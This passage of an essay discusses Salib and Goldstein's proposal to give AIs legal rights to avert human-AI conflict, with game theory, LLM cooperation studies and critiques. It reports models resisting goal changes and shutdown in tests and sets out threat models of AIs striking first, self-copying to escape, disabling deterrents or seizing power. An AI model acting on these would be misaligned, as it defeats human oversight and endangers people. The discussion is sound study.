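Salib and Goldstein propose granting the rights early, and suggest that the best time is as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit. While AIs are still weak, humans could force them to work for nothing, so letting them keep some of their earnings costs humans money. That cost makes the grant a more convincing sign of peaceful intentions than a promise.

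### Disagreement about who would win

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) starts from the fact that most conflicts don't end in war, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, and war would destroy 20% of it. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% from fighting, so any deal that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than war.

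Bargaining can fail when private information leads the two sides to disagree about who would win a war. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects war to yield 56% of what is at stake, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is unusually likely between humans and AIs because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and each side might bluff about its strength.

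The low status of AIs could make war more likely, even if the AIs did not mind being held in contempt. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile slaves, and someone who believes that humans are certain to win has no reason to bargain.

Goldstein also suggests that if people keep treating AIs as low in status, relations between humans and AIs could resemble the worst ethnic conflicts, and that leaders might blame AIs for unemployment. This part of the argument relies on an analogy with human groups, whose members can feel humiliated and afraid.

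### Promises that cannot be trusted

Bargaining can also fail when both sides agree about the odds of winning a war but neither trusts the other to keep a deal. Suppose humans have an 80% chance of winning now but only a 30% chance in five years. If war destroys 20% of the resources, fighting now gives humans an expected 64% of the original total. In five years, the AI could expect 56% from war, so humans could get at most 44% from a deal. The AI might promise them 70% permanently, but it would have a strong incentive to demand new terms once it was stronger. Humans who foresee this may attack now, and an AI that expects them to may attack first.

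Goldstein expects AI to cause larger and more sudden shifts in power than any human rival has, particularly if AI systems improve themselves. Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that agrees to have an off-switch, for example, becomes weaker and so less able to insist on the rest of the deal.

Goldstein recommends giving AIs property and contract rights because trade can make peace more valuable. Goldstein also proposes better measurement of AI abilities and a cap on how fast they grow. Rights alone would not reveal how strong each side was or keep the balance of power steady.

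### The mathematics of reciprocity

People often keep bargains without courts because they expect to meet again. The deal over the vaccine shows when this works. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Someone who always cooperates with such a player expects 3 ÷ (1 − w), where w is again the chance of another round. Someone who cheats gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w ÷ (1 − w). Cooperation pays at least as well if:

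w ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

Two players who are more likely than not to meet again can cooperate without a judge. This challenges the idea that AIs need legal rights to trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that reputation works well among neighbours, but that an AI economy would involve too many strangers.

Permanent retaliation is dangerous when players make mistakes, because one missed payment ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they then take turns defecting. Each player's payoff alternates between 5 and 0, so the average falls from 3 to 2.5 per round. Occasionally letting a defection go unanswered would end the cycle.

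Reciprocity also can't deter a first strike that leaves the victim unable to respond. Goldstein notes that retaliating in kind requires each side to have something comparable to lose. Human armies may spare each other's cities for fear of reprisals, but an AI may have no cities or civilians.

### How language models play

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that defected once and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it became forgiving.

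GPT-4 may have been imitating permanent retaliation, a standard strategy in game theory textbooks, although its behaviour looks like a grudge. A remark about mistakes changed how it played, which suggests that its unforgiving behaviour was not fixed. A company whose AI agents negotiate with people could tell the agents that late payments are often accidental.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models differ widely in how often they cooperate. In 51,906 trials covering 38 games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI's models, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The developer was the best predictor of how cooperative a model was, so training probably has a large effect.

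Anthropic's leading models cooperated 57% of the time even in the final round of games with a known end, when defecting carries no risk of retaliation. This is a problem for an argument that relies on AIs following their incentives. A model that cooperates when it gains nothing by it may not need contract rights to stay peaceful, and a model that almost never cooperates might ignore them. However, points in a short game are a poor substitute for survival, and a future AI with long-term goals may act very differently.

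Researchers have also run tournaments that include mistakes. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026 tournament study) covers models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. Matches last 1,000 rounds and use the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In some matches, each move has a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

If each move has a 10% chance of being flipped, two players who retaliate permanently would have a 12% chance of getting through ten rounds without a flipped move (0.9²⁰). Two tit-for-tat players would spend about equal time in each of the four outcomes and average (5 + 3 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points per round. Agents that deal with people will encounter many mistakes, so how they respond to an apparent betrayal may matter as much as how often they initially cooperate. *Not a Monolith* (2026) applies the same design to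 models from four Chinese labs and reports differences between the labs.

### Grievance, fear and imitation

An AI that people mistreat could come into conflict with them because it resents the treatment, because it expects them to shut it down or replace it, or because it imitates stories in which machines rebel.

The proposal addresses AI systems' fear of shutdown. Insults don't change the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's analysis, so an owner who plans to delete an AI is just as dangerous whether courteous or rude. As evidence of the danger, they cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. Enforceable rights would give such a system something to lose by attacking and another way to get what it wants.

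Rights might also help with grievances, since an AI that could sue would have an alternative to revenge. In the overwork experiment, unequal pay had little effect on agents' stated attitudes, while repeated rejection without a reason had a clear effect. If those answers are informative, a fair way to appeal might help more than being able to earn and keep money.

Giving AI systems rights would do least to prevent conflict that arises from imitation. An AI could own property and still act out a rebellion it had read about. To prevent that, developers would have to change its training or instructions.

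A model that resists shutdown in a test may be protecting its goal or imitating a familiar story, and it is hard to tell which. To help distinguish the two, researchers could tell some models that a successor will finish their task after the shutdown. A model protecting its goal should then resist less. If the model is imitating fiction, its resistance should depend more on how closely the scenario resembles a film.

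The matplotlib dispute shows another limit of the proposal. The right to make contracts covers only deals with willing partners, so the maintainers could still have refused the agent's code. The duties that come with legal status might have helped more, because Shambaugh could then have sued an agent that had its own money.

### Rights as a source of power

Salib and Goldstein take seriously the objection that an AI able to earn money can also buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Rights might prevent a war that humans had some chance of winning, but the AI could then grow rich and start a war that humans were sure to lose.

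They reply that this is a danger only if an AI of roughly human power can use its rights to become so strong that it no longer fears or needs people. To prevent that, they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from investing in weapons or from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and could require them to disclose how they use computing power. An AI that broke these rules would lose money or the right to trade. They would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

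Salib and Goldstein conclude that where rights make a difference, they are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. But this conclusion depends on their claim that war is practically certain without rights. If better training or security could keep AIs under control for another twenty years, granting them wealth now would be a much worse bet. The AIs' duties also work only if humans can detect violations and enforce the penalties, which gets harder as AIs become more capable.

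In reply to the worry that humans could never take the rights back, they say they expect people to unite against AI rights if an AI does something terrifying. But a well-behaved AI would then have to worry that it could lose its own rights because of another AI's crime. That fear is reasonable, since in the experiments by Manoli and colleagues, one AI's misconduct made people less inclined to think that other AIs deserved respect. Revoking only the offender's rights would give the others a better reason to stay peaceful.

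*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights, giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computing resources it needs to exist. It also suggests that AIs would value the law as protection against one another. That could give them a reason to help enforce it. However, inalienable ownership would make a dangerous AI much harder to shut down.

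### Keeping an off-switch

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the fear that rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous AI. It argues that human rights conflict all the time and that courts have long experience balancing them. The newsletter Future of Citizenship draws a comparison with prison: the state can lock people up without denying that they have rights, as long as the process is fair and open to independent review.

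*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that a company can recall a faulty product without considering the product's interests, but could not do the same to a person with fundamental rights. The paper argues that the more the law takes an AI's wants into account, the more rational it is for the AI to work within the law.

The proposal's weak point is that a hearing takes weeks, while an AI that is copying itself across the internet could escape in minutes. The law could allow an immediate shutdown with a hearing afterwards, just as police can arrest a suspect before the trial. In one respect, an AI is easier to treat fairly than a human prisoner, because its operator can save its weights and restart it unchanged if the shutdown was a mistake.

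But this compromise might not remove the AI's reason to strike first. An AI that cares only about a task with a deadline would lose a great deal from a pause, even if the hearing were fair. The AI would also have to trust a human judge.

### Systems that may have no interests

Pope Leo XIV rejects the idea of AI rights. He told AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that "machines are tools, not persons", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. The speech repeated a passage from an encyclical published in May and excerpted as *A valuable tool that requires vigilance* (Pope Leo XIV). The encyclical says that AI systems have no experiences or bodies, feel neither joy nor pain, and only imitate understanding.

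In *RTMH*, Zvi disagrees with the encyclical's denial that AIs can think or be minds, and cites similar remarks by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Salib and Goldstein don't have to settle this question to argue for AI rights. The law gives corporations contract and property rights because the results are useful, even though corporations feel nothing.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on AIs that pursue stable goals, and it is less clear that current systems have any. A chatbot with no plans for its earnings has little reason to care about property. It may also bargain badly. One source they cite describes a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. Salib and Goldstein compare such systems to children, who can usually cancel their contracts by law.

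### Who answers for the harm

The Pope also warned that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility and leave victims "to confront a faceless entity". Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* takes this to mean that companies could use their AI's legal status to shield themselves from lawsuits.

In the matplotlib case, the operator stayed anonymous, and would have had another excuse if the agent had been a legal person. A victim who won a case against an agent could recover only the money in its account, which might be as little as £10.

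Lawmakers could avoid this by making the company liable alongside the AI. But then the company would want to control what the AI did, and the AI could not freely make the deals meant to keep the peace. Giving the AI more independence would make it less fair to blame the company.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made a related case in a 2010 essay, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, using "slaves" to mean servants that people own. Bryson argued that people should remain responsible for robots because people design them and choose their goals. She also argued that treating robots as companions diverts care and resources from humans. She advised against building robots to which anyone would owe obligations.

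Bryson disagrees with Salib and Goldstein mainly about whether people can choose AIs' goals. If people can, a capable AI can be a safe servant, and giving it rights needlessly creates a problem. Salib and Goldstein assume that developers will fail to give AIs the goals they intend, in which case calling an AI a servant would not make it behave like one.

### When AI no longer needs people

Salib and Goldstein use the theory of comparative advantage to argue that an AI could have reason to trade with humans even if it could do everything better and more cheaply than they could. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of legal work. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant is slower.

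An AI that wanted to discover as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its servers, because computing power used for maintenance would be unavailable for mathematics. This arrangement works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced computer chips, so an AI that was short of chips could keep employing them. But humans need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might seize the world's power supply and let them starve.

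Comparative advantage also shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking the other side's resources by force. The lawyer can't seize the accountant's office and replace the accountant with a copy of herself. If an AI could, peace would depend on how much it would lose by going to war.

Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest ways to keep conflict with humans very damaging for AIs, such as a system that would cripple advanced chip production if humans were about to lose. This might work, but it relies on deterring AIs with a threat, and an AI might try to disable the system first.

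Goldstein introduced the argument on the forum LessWrong in *Will AI and humanity go to war*. A commenter there compared people facing a very powerful AI to ants facing humans, and said that learning to negotiate would be only a small part of how the ants stayed alive. Salib and Goldstein agree that bargaining fails against an AI that strong, but they think the AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, able to win while losing almost nothing and to do everything it wanted without running short of anything.

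The AI must also not know when trade will stop being useful. If it expected to stop needing human help on a certain date, it would have no reason to keep the peace after that, and humans who knew the date would have a reason to attack before it.

Even while trade continues, people may not offer AIs good terms. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gains 3 from every deal, but people in the bargaining experiment gave less to players labelled as AI than to players labelled as human. An AI that earned 1 per deal would need more than 5,000 deals, instead of 1,667, for trade to be worth more to it than an attack.

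### Whether safety and welfare conflict

Many methods for keeping AI safe would be troubling if AI systems had interests. Developers monitor them constantly, deceive them in tests, rewrite their goals and shut them down. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that these methods create a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare.

Salib and Goldstein think their proposal largely avoids the conflict. An AI with money and legal protection could pursue whatever turned out to be good for it without anyone having to solve the problem of consciousness first. They also think people are more likely to grant rights that make humans safer than rights that only help AIs, given how little most consumers will pay to reduce the suffering of farm animals.

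The proposal's restrictions show that the conflict remains. Its proponents concede that safety is not the only thing that matters morally, but they would deny AIs privacy, reproduction and self-improvement to keep humans safe. If AIs turned out to value these, the restrictions could harm them a great deal.

Some measures would both protect any interests AI systems have and reduce the risk of conflict, with few drawbacks for people. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation takes almost nothing away from its users. Developers could also promise to keep the weights of every model they retire, which would make shutdown less final for an AI that has interests and give any AI less reason to resist it.
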